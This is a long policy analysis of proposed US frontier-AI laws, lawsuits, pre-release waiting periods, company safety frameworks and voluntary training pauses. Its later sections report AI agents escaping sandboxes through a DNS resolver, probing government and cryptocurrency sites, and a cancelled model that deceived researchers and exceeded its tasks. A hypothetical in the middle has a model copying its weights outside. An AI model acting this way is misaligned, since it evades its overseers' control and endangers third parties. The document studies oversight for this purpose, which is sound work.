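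States would keep some influence under the bill. Their attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and could sue developers for breaking many of the disclosure and auditing rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per day of violation. Enforcement would be stronger than California's is now, as long as Congress did not later weaken the rules.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 in 2025 to reject an earlier attempt to preempt state AI laws, according to the Office of Senator Warner. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Office of Senator Schatz calls this policy an "AI moratorium" and has announced a bill to repeal it.

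### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January. Any bill not passed by 3 January lapses with the old Congress, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). At the end of September, Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" on AI but no legislation (Roll Call, 2026, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*).

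The new majority will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get a vote. Cruz will lose the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, although a single senator can still block a request for unanimous consent. Most bills will also need some Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster. The president can veto whatever passes, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Trump in September as still opposed to regulation.

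A law on audits and incident reports seems more likely in 2027 than a compulsory delay, because it has sponsors in both parties and the companies are already used to similar state rules. The emergency power could pass in the same package. The package may also have to preempt state laws, since Republicans have wanted that in return for federal rules. Democrats who have spent two years defending state laws will probably demand more than transparency in exchange for preemption.

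### The courts

Some groups have gone to court rather than wait for Congress. On 12 November, Public Citizen, which had signed the September letter, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

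California's Unfair Competition Law forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. Private plaintiffs can't win damages under it, but they can ask for an injunction, a court order to stop the practice, so the law suits people who want a halt rather than compensation. California is also a good place to seek an injunction because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there.

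One obstacle for the nonprofits is that a private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property because of the practice. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2023, in a case against the insurer Aetna, that an organisation can meet this test by diverting its resources to counter a practice that threatens its mission. Public Citizen and the others may be able to show they did this, but spending on the lawsuit itself doesn't count.

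They would then have to show that developing frontier models is unfair in the legal sense. Under one test, California courts weigh the harm of a practice against its usefulness. The leaders' warnings are good evidence that the companies knew about the danger, but someone who believes a technology is dangerous can still reasonably think its benefits are worth the risk. A judge may also decline to rule, reasoning that such a complex question of economic policy belongs to the legislature. If the judge did order a halt, somebody would have to define which models it covered and what would end it.

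Florida's attorney general went to court in September. A state attorney general can sue more easily than a nonprofit because consumer protection laws, including Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, usually let the office seek an injunction without having lost money itself. But the attorney general would still have to connect the harm to a practice that the law forbids, and a Florida court might hesitate to control research in California.

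Neither the Florida request nor the nonprofits' suit seems to have delayed a model so far, and the suit was only three weeks old in early December. An injunction against all frontier development looks unlikely. If the suit survives the companies' first attempts to have it dismissed, though, the nonprofits could demand internal documents and question executives under oath about what the companies knew before the summer's break-ins.

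## How would a binding waiting period work?

A binding waiting period would apply to every model above a certain threshold, including those nobody suspects of being dangerous. A court order or an emergency suspension, by contrast, stops a model after somebody has found a reason to worry about it. How much protection a waiting period gives depends on details such as when it starts and what happens if the regulator hasn't responded by the last day.

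Two new bills in Congress deal with some of these details. On 19 November three members of the House, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws. A full draft appeared in the first week of December, as did Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares both with Representative Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, although the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have.

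### What if the regulator stays silent?

A waiting period can end in permission unless the regulator objects, or in refusal unless the regulator approves. US law already contains both.

| What has to wait | Period | If the regulator stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| First trial of a new drug in people | 30 days | The trial can start |
| Large merger | 30 days in most cases | The companies can merge |
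| Sale of a new drug | Target of 10 months for a standard review or 6 for a priority one, after a 60-day check of the application | The company can't sell the drug |
| New airliner design | No fixed limit; an application stays valid for five years | Airlines can't fly it |

Regulators can get more time under both 30-day rules. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) thinks a trial would expose volunteers to an unreasonable risk, or has too little information to judge, it can impose a clinical hold. The company then can't start the trial until the FDA allows it. In a merger, the antitrust agencies can demand more evidence, which extends the wait until 30 days after the companies supply it. The agencies still have to persuade a court to block the merger.

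The choice of default matters most when the regulator is short of staff. Suppose it can test two models a month and developers submit five. If developers may release a model when the regulator hasn't responded by the deadline, three models a month are released untested. If they must wait for approval, the queue grows by three a month and reaches 36 after a year.

Default refusal also puts the burden of proof on the developer. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), which uses the FDA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as models, counts this as an advantage, because a developer would have to argue that its model is safe before starting work. But officials could also block a company by doing nothing, without giving a reason a judge could examine. Developers have grounds to worry about this after the dispute over Fable 5.

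Under the MONITOR Act, nobody could release an advanced model without approval. Senators proposed a similar bill in December 2024, which would have created an AI Safety Review Office that could keep risky models off the market. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the bill as defunct in its entry *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). At the other extreme, the evaluator in OpenAI's plan for a federal law could not block a release, so the developer could go ahead even after an explicit objection, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

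The clinical trial rule looks like the best starting point for most models. A developer could release a model if the regulator didn't object during the waiting period, but after a written finding of serious danger, the developer would need the regulator's approval. Open-weight models should always need approval before release, because nobody can recall them afterward.

### Where the comparisons fail

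A clinical trial begins with a small number of volunteers, and doctors watch them for side effects. Previewing an AI model with a few partners is similar, but only if somebody monitors what they do with the model. A public release is less similar because it can reach millions of people on its first day.

Courts can undo a merger, though with difficulty, by ordering the company to sell what it bought, but they can't retrieve a copy of a model once it has been stolen or published. Merging companies also have to stay separate during the waiting period, whereas a developer can use its new model internally unless the law prohibits it.

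Drug approval works because every pill contains the same compound, so the FDA can apply the results of a trial of one batch to the next. An AI developer can change a model's instructions, tools or classifiers in an afternoon, and the product on sale is then not quite the one that was tested. AI models may also behave differently when they are being tested, which drugs don't. The FDA's pace would be unworkable too. According to Amodei, a drug candidate typically takes 7–8 years to get through the whole regulatory pipeline, and an AI model that old would be obsolete.

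*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* explains that the FAA separates approval of a design from "approval to manufacture duplicate products". The second step has no equivalent for software, which anyone with the files can copy perfectly. But aviation also shows that a long review can miss a dangerous update. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017 after about five years, as an amendment to a certificate from 1967, and Boeing's own employees did much of the checking on the agency's behalf. Two of the aircraft then crashed, killing 346 people, after new flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had made that software more powerful during development, but the reviewers took the change to be small, and FAA officials did not fully understand it.

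### Which models have to wait?

Legislators can choose which models a waiting period covers based on the computing power used to train them, what they can do, the size of the developer, or when the developer starts using them internally.

| Trigger | Main advantage | How a developer could avoid it, or progress overtake it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developers know it before training starts | More efficient training; more computing power at the time of use |
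| Measured capability | It is closest to the actual danger | Many small updates; weak tests; a model that hides its ability |
| Company size | It can cover everything a large developer does | A rich startup with no revenue |
| Internal deployment | The wait begins before the model can do research | Calling ordinary use "testing" |

Training compute has become the most outdated measure for deciding which models a rule covers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that earlier compute thresholds would have missed the first reasoning models, which do better by working through a problem at length before they answer. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) found that nearly every major regulation relied on the assumption that progress comes mainly from larger pretraining runs.

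The July text of the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay below it by splitting the training into stages. The regulator could raise the threshold but not lower it, so if models trained with 10²⁵ operations became dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law. In the framework it published with Amodei's June essay, Anthropic (2026) suggests starting at 10²⁵ operations and adding a capability threshold later, because dangerous models may need less and less compute.

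A developer could get around a capability threshold by releasing small updates. Suppose a model has to wait if it scores at least ten points higher on a hacking test than the version before it. Five updates that each add four points would raise the score by 20, and none of them would have to wait. Anthropic's framework has this weakness in its rule on system cards, which a developer would have to publish when a model is materially more capable than any it has "previously deployed". Once a small update is deployed, the next one is compared with it. A regulator could fix this by comparing every new version with the last one it reviewed. Merger law already does something similar, because a buyer has to count the shares it already owns as well as the ones it is about to buy.

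Company size is easy to measure, but a bad definition can leave out developers that matter. The July FRONTIER Act counts a developer as "large" only if it has both $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A startup that raised $20 billion to build a superintelligence in secret would not count as large if it sold nothing. Anthropic's version avoids this by covering companies above its compute threshold that have either $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual research spending.

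Internal deployment is the hardest trigger to observe from outside. The July bill defines deployment as giving a model to third parties, which leaves out internal use, and it exempts sharing a model mainly to develop or evaluate it. A developer could try to describe a large partner preview as an evaluation. The SAFE AI Act would require testing before both internal use and release. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes starting oversight even earlier. Developers would first notify the government of planned training runs, then submit risk assessments for them, and perhaps eventually need approval.

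No single trigger works well, so a law would probably need several. It could use spending to decide which companies to cover, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* recommends in its proposal to regulate firms and all their models. A covered company's waiting period would begin when its staff start using a new model in their work, when capability has risen materially since the last review, or when the company weakens a safeguard. Bug fixes and stronger filters would not trigger a wait.

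### Starting the clock

The waiting period should start when the testers confirm that they have everything they need. If it started when the developer announced the model, the developer could use up the time by handing things over slowly. To stop the testers from stalling, the law could give them three days to list what is missing.

Anthropic's list of what evaluators should receive includes the developer's most capable models, unredacted risk reports and reasonable answers to questions. To test a model seriously, evaluators also need the version without refusal training, the planned safeguards, the model's written reasoning and the records of earlier incidents. The developer should register a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one weight. Inspectors could then check whether the model on sale is the one the evaluators tested.

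The bills differ on who should do the testing. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, while the other two would rely on independent verification organisations. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government has to test first, because the private market for this work doesn't exist yet, and that it must always be able to step in if private testers fail. Private testers also need clients, and Anthropic warns of "evaluator shopping", in which developers choose the least demanding evaluator. It suggests rating evaluators and randomly assigning those with good ratings to developers. Under the July FRONTIER Act, evaluators could lose their licences if models they had passed turned out to be inadequately protected.

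### Extensions and appeals

A regulator should need more evidence to impose a longer delay. A two-week extension might require only a statement that the testers ran out of time, while a hold with no end date should require a documented danger.

Anthropic's June framework would give an agency grounds to act in four situations: the required reports or evaluations are missing, the evaluator is unqualified or has a conflict of interest, the evaluator had too little time or access, or an assessment finds a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. In one version, the agency could not act on its own view of the risk. It would also have to go to court for a remedy, and any emergency order would lapse unless the court upheld it.

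The bill that Anthropic has since pitched to Congress appears to be much narrower. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), which summarises Politico's account of the confidential draft, says the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that the FRONTIER Act calls catastrophic. Anthropic says the draft represents its June proposals. But a tester who needed another two weeks would have no imminent risk to report, so the draft seems to omit the ground for blocking a model that matters most for a waiting period.

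Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. That would be true if the bill replaced powers the government already has, such as export controls. If it left those powers in place, a new power that officials could rarely use would be weak but not harmful.

Developers also need a quick appeal. A judge could hear the case within two weeks while the model stays on hold. The judge would only have to decide whether the regulator had followed the procedure and had evidence for its finding, not whether the model was safe.

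### One model, two outcomes

Suppose a 30-day rule like the one for clinical trials covers both release and general internal use. A developer submits a model on 1 March but forgets to include the version without refusal training. It supplies that version on 4 March, which becomes day 1, so day 30 is 2 April.

If all goes well, the testers finish their work by day 22, including a check that the developer has repaired a jailbreak they found. They send in a clean report on day 27. The regulator does nothing, and the developer releases the model on 3 April. If the law required approval instead, an official would have to sign the report. The model might come out on the same day, or it might be delayed for weeks because another department hadn't replied.

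Suppose that on day 25, 28 March, the testers discover that the model copied its own weights to an outside server in 4 of 2,000 simulated runs. They have to rule out a mistake in the simulation, and the developer has to find the cause. If the regulator could not extend the window, the developer could release the model six days later with the fault still in it, and would have good reason to answer questions slowly until then.

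Under the clinical trial rule, the regulator issues a written finding on day 26 and the waiting period stops running. Only the people working on the fault may use the model. The developer retrains it for three weeks from 30 March, the testers repeat the full tests in ten days, and the regulator takes five days to decide. The model comes out on 5 May, 32 days later than in the clean case. If the retrained model still copies itself, the developer has to start again.

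The developer might instead prove on day 29 that the test had told the model to use that server. The regulator would then withdraw the finding and restart the clock, and the launch would slip by a few days. That seems a reasonable delay for checking the finding.

The regulator might not have been able to stop this model under the standard reportedly in Anthropic's draft. Four cases in 2,000 show a dangerous tendency, but it would be hard to call the resulting harm imminent.

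### Enforcing the wait

A fine works only if it is larger than what the developer would earn by launching early. For example, a company whose new model would bring in an extra $20 million a day would gain $600 million by skipping a 30-day wait.

| Penalty, if applied to this company | Cost of launching 30 days early |
|---|---|
| US merger rules, about $53,000 a day | $1.6 million |
| Minimum in Warner's July bill, $100,000 a day | $3 million |
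| FRONTIER Act, up to $1 million per violation per day | $30 million for one violation |
| FRONTIER Act, breach of an emergency order, $10 million a day | $300 million |
| EU AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover | $1.5 billion |

Only the European maximum fine exceeds the gain from a violation. The $1 million fine described in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) applies to each violation. A developer might commit several at once, but it would lose money only if it committed more than 20 a day. Anthropic recommends penalties that rise with global revenue and repeated violations. These would work better than a fixed fine, which a growing company can soon afford.

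The size of the fine also depends on the chance of getting caught. An early public launch would be obvious, but a developer might keep early internal use secret. If inspectors would discover only one case in four, the fine would have to be four times the gain, or $2.4 billion in this example. Protection for whistleblowers and access logs that the developer can't edit would raise the odds of discovery, so a smaller fine would be enough.

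A regulator also needs qualified staff. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, that bill would require one new office to license the verifiers, define which updates count as substantial, review the coverage thresholds, read incident reports and advise on emergency orders. The office could charge fees to offset some of its costs. The FDA charges companies more than $4 million for a typical new drug application and commits to target dates in return. The fee is the same whether or not the FDA approves the drug, so it doesn't reward approval.

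Building such an agency takes time. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, a delay Hashim considers the bill's biggest problem, although the power to issue emergency orders would begin almost immediately. If the waiting period started before the testers were ready, it would mostly delay models without anyone examining them. Congress could begin with the few largest developers and lend the regulator staff from CAISI.

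Testers become a target for thieves because they handle versions of the model with the safeguards removed. Anthropic would require them to protect these versions in proportion to the damage a theft could do. Much of the testing might have to take place on the developer's computers, under rules that bar the developer from seeing which questions the testers ask.

An order addressed only to the developer may not take a model offline, because cloud companies such as Amazon may also host it. The law would have to let the regulator order cloud companies to stop serving the model under any name and to preserve the records that show who used it. If the developer is based abroad, the American cloud company may be the only company that a US court can easily reach.

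The law would also need an exception for cyber defence. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues warn in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that a 30-day hold could leave companies with a known security flaw for an extra month when the next model already contains the fix. A regulator could let developers repair existing models immediately, and let named hospitals, utilities and software maintainers use a new model early to find holes in their own systems. Developers would be tempted to use this early access to launch the model to favoured customers. The regulator could discourage that by limiting the number of users, logging what they do and forbidding developers to charge more than their costs.

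## Do companies' own promises buy time?

No American law yet requires a waiting period, so the developers that waited in 2026 did so under government pressure or by choice. Since 2023 they have promised to test their models and to hold back dangerous ones. Few of those promises specify a length of time, and Anthropic withdrew the strictest one in February 2026, shortly before its models became good enough at hacking to alarm the government.

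### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test new models before release, partly with outside experts, for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They did not say how long they would test or which results would stop a release. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024.

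Wang, Huang and colleagues compared the promises with the public record in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). OpenAI scored highest of the 16 companies, with 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. Because the researchers could score only what companies had disclosed, a company that scored zero may have good security it hasn't made public, but outsiders can't tell whether it kept its promise.

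That July, OpenAI also promised to use a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to learn how to control superintelligent AI. It disbanded the team doing this work less than a year later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that share.

The next round of commitments came closer to a promise to stop. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, agreed to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, in which each company would set its own thresholds for intolerable risk. They committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

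Some companies were late. xAI published a draft in February 2025, promised a final version within three months and took six. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published the model's first safety report about three weeks later. In a letter, sixty British legislators accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, which Google denied. The dispute was about publishing the results. Google may well have done the tests on time, but outsiders could not know that when the model came out.

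By the end of 2025, 12 companies had published frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, graded them against 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every point would have scored 52%. The criteria were demanding for an industry that had been writing such documents for only two years. But hardly any company had specified the level of capability at which it would pause development. This was one of the most common gaps, and it matters a great deal for delay.

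### What would make each company stop?

The frameworks differ in which activities they would stop and in how much attention they pay to competitors.

| Framework | What would make the company stop | Who decides | If a rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.0, February 2026 | A significant risk of catastrophe while Anthropic leads the field | The company's leaders | The promise to delay applies only if Anthropic is ahead |
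| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | "High" ability: no release without safeguards. "Critical" ability: no further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | The company's leaders, advised by an internal safety group; a board committee can overrule them | OpenAI may lower its requirements |
| Google DeepMind, version 3, September 2025 | No release of a model at a critical level until the company accepts a written case that it is safe | Internal governance bodies | Google's adoption of the measures may depend on whether others adopt them |
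| Meta, version 1.1, February 2025 | High risk: no release. Critical risk: no further development | Senior leaders | Meta counts only dangers that its model would "uniquely" enable |
| xAI, August 2025 | An imminent threat of serious harm, after which xAI may temporarily shut the system down | The staff responsible for each risk | No specific rule, but xAI may release a risky model that helps defenders more than attackers |

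Every company leaves the decision to its own people. OpenAI's board committee is the strongest internal check in the table, because its members don't run the company day to day, but they are still OpenAI's directors.

OpenAI's clause on rivals lets it lower its requirements only if another developer has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also confirm that the risk has really changed, say publicly that it is lowering its requirements, and judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Meta's definition of risk has a similar effect, because Meta's model doesn't uniquely enable something that criminals can already do with a competitor's model.

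This reasoning works fairly well for misuse but badly for misalignment. Once anyone can use one model to break into hospitals, withholding a second model with the same ability protects the hospitals very little. But suppose two companies each have a model with a 2% chance of escaping control and causing a disaster. If the two chances are independent, the second company to run its model nearly doubles the total risk, from 2% to almost 4%.

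Vague wording can also weaken a framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for a model with high hacking ability. The dispute has legal importance only because of California's SB 53, which obliges large developers to follow their own frameworks. If the accusation is correct, OpenAI broke that law. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work by themselves for long periods. A company that both writes and interprets a rule has an advantage in such a dispute.

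### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to pause the training of more powerful models, or delay their release, whenever its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities. The policy allowed one exception, for an emergency in which a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its rules only after consulting governments.

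The second version, in October 2024, had a much wider exception. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little to the danger. If it lowered the safeguards, it promised to acknowledge how high the overall risk was and to press the US government for regulation.

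In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its stricter security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, days before it first applied that standard to a model. This was a smaller change, and a company can have good reasons to correct a standard when it first has to meet it. But the timing made it hard for outsiders to tell whether Anthropic was correcting the standard or just making it easier to meet.

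Version 3.0 dropped the unconditional promise. It took effect on 24 February 2026, the same day Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to wide use by its staff. Anthropic now promises to delay development if its leaders believe both that it is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. It also promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to publish regular risk reports and a plan for improving its safeguards. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping training models while competitors raced ahead.

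Kaplan's argument has some merit. If the most careful developer stops and the others don't, the least careful may end up with the strongest model. Regular reports may also do more good than a promise that everyone expects the company to break. But the new condition makes a stop unlikely in a close race. Two developers could each believe that they are three weeks behind the other and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Under a rule like Anthropic's both would carry on, whereas the original promise would have stopped them.

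In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He didn't say what evidence would convince him. The 2023 promise at least included a test that an employee could have used to check the company's conduct.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump signed the newest American promise on 29 September 2026 with six company leaders: Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia. The document is two pages long, including a page of signatures (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump had ordered federal agencies that same day to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", so the title does not mean that the companies had built superintelligence.

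Companies that train and deploy frontier models should implement four layers of checks under the accord:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and are meant to stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
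3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The accord says that companies "should" act, but some news reports made it sound stronger. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reported that companies "must" act and that the document "mandates" the four layers. In the accord's text, most of which the same article reproduces, the leaders do add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". So it's a real promise, but nobody can enforce it. It doesn't penalize a company that does nothing, create a government review, or oblige anyone to publish what the auditors find. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should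 too* (2026) pointed out that it doesn't name any auditors either.

The accord also has no trigger and no waiting period. A company could set up all four layers and still release every model on the day it had planned. The board might delay a model after a bad audit, but it would be free to ignore the audit.

The third layer has a subtler weakness, which is that the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's staff let the test continue despite an alarm. An auditor who looked only at the monitoring tool would have found that it worked. The fourth layer might have helped more if the alarm had reached the board committee in time.

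The accord does, however, cover training as well as deployment, which most of the American laws and review schemes do not. It directly addresses models that break into other people's systems. Four separate groups should also now hear about a serious problem, which makes it harder for one manager to hide it.

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei called it only "a start". David Sacks treated it as a success in itself and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Londono, of the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed it as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered (2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier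 AI Is an Innovative Solution*). Duball took it as a sign that the United States would stick to self-regulation (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

Amodei has since written that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. That overstates the similarity, because a company could satisfy the accord's third layer with an auditor who visits occasionally and sees only what managers choose to provide.

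Companies were still making new promises in December. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the signatories of the ten Dumfries House Principles for "responsible development", which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the negotiations took two months and that the Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit focused on British-American relations, drafted the text.

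### When companies made themselves wait

Developers were delaying models long before they had frameworks. OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the full version until November because it feared people would use it to mass-produce false or abusive text. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about six months on safety work before releasing it. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and kept it private, partly because it did not want to start a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and a race began anyway. Waiting gave Anthropic more time to study Claude but did not delay the arrival of chatbots.

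#### Claude Mythos Preview

The delay of Mythos Preview did more for other people, because it gave software maintainers nine weeks to find and repair flaws before Fable 5 came out. By late June OpenAI had GPT-5.6, whose similar abilities worried officials. The maintainers therefore had about 11 weeks before a second American company was ready to release a comparable model.

Partners had to fix the flaws, so they could confirm that the flaws were real, but not that Anthropic held the model back only for safety. They were also paying for the model, so the delay cost Anthropic less than withholding it from everyone would have. The delay was still voluntary, and it protected people who had never heard of the model.

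#### OpenAI's first training pause

OpenAI stopped some of its training in late July. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* gives two reasons: the Hugging Face break-in and tests indicating that the coming Astra model might have "critical" hacking ability. For two weeks the company did no reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release, and used the time to tighten and test its research environments. On 18 August its largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

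The second reason matters because "critical" is the category in which OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to development until adequate safeguards have been specified. The pause is the clearest case in 2026 of a company stopping at roughly the point set in its own framework. But OpenAI decided that its safeguards were good enough and launched Astra on 3 September, 16 days after it announced the pause.

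The repairs failed within five weeks of the announcement. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found that it could reach a DNS resolver, which translates website names into numerical addresses. It used the resolver to send questions to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026) concluded in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the earlier improvements had been insufficient. OpenAI had spent its two weeks on a real problem, but nobody outside the company had checked the repairs before training resumed.

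#### The second pause

The second pause was wider. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that "all inference for our most capable models remains stopped", so staff could not run those models even for their own work. OpenAI said it would restart after confirming the repair and attacking the system further to look for other gaps. That is a better rule than a fixed number of days, although OpenAI both set the condition and decided whether it had been met.

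Accounts differ on how long the pause lasted. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, which would put the start on the day of the escape. AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) dates the decision to 25 September, which would make the pause about six days long. Carroll's word "remains" fits the earlier date better. The discrepancy illustrates a general problem with voluntary pauses. If OpenAI had promised its rivals an 11-day pause, they could not have checked afterwards whether it kept its promise.

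The second pause did lead to a permanent change. According to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, OpenAI barred internet access when training its frontier models. Many people would have expected that precaution before the first of the two break-ins.

Outsiders cannot tell from the internet whether a company's chips are idle, though they can sometimes see what escaped agents do, because the agents leave traces on other people's computers. Transluce, which had earlier traced agents to a government website, found signs that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. Kahn reported that OpenAI had not responded to questions about this.

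#### GPT-6.1 Astra

A few days after announcing the second pause, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. It had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at completing tasks without help. In internal tests, the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions that went beyond its tasks. Gangwar (2026) describes the decision in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, based on a Wall Street Journal report.

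This is perhaps the best evidence that a company will hold back a model for misalignment and not just for misuse. OpenAI lost a planned launch in a year when its competitors were releasing new models every few months. But it replaced the model with GPT-6.2 Astra by the end of November, so customers waited only weeks for an improvement. Outside testers don't seem to have published anything about the cancelled version, so nobody outside OpenAI can say whether it was clearly worse than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release.

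OpenAI may also have hurt its position with investors. Altman said in September that the company would postpone its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu adds that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors in the meantime, which would lessen the effect of the delay.

#### Anthropic's steps of November 2026

Anthropic announced four steps at the end of November. It delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks and adopted the 14-day research wait as an experiment. It is also holding some releases until their safeguards improve and has moved more than 100 employees to safety work. Amodei presents the steps as a first demonstration of the law he wants Congress to pass.

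Anthropic took these steps because of a policy argument and the general speed of progress. No particular incident or test result forced it to act, which sets these steps apart from OpenAI's pauses. That is to Anthropic's credit if one thinks developers should slow down before something goes wrong. It also means that no specific condition has to be met before Anthropic speeds up again. Amodei writes only that the company hopes to "formalize" the steps over time.

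The six weeks matter most, because they delay the creation of a stronger model and not just its sale. But they probably slow Anthropic's progress by less than six weeks, since its researchers can keep designing the next model and can improve existing ones with the chips that pretraining would have used. The extra safety staff will slow other work if they come from teams that make models more capable, though less if Anthropic replaces them.

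The two-week research wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for everyone, and too short for a full evaluation. The trial could still answer some practical questions, such as how to keep a new model away from Anthropic's researchers while other employees use it, and how often people ask for exceptions. If Anthropic published the answers, they would help whoever writes a law.

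The embedded evaluators who have begun work at Anthropic are well placed to confirm all four steps. None seems to have done so publicly as of early December.

| Delay | Trigger | Length | Use of the time | Cost | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Hacking ability | Nine weeks until a similar model reached the public | Maintainers repaired software | Lost public sales, partly offset by paying partners | Partners could check the flaws |
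| OpenAI's first pause | Hugging Face break-in; signs of "critical" hacking ability | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | New security controls | Delayed training | None published; the controls failed in September |
| OpenAI's second pause | An agent's escape on 20 September | 11 days, or about six by another account | Repair, further attacks on the system, internet access barred | Training and internal use stopped | Transluce found signs of related activity |
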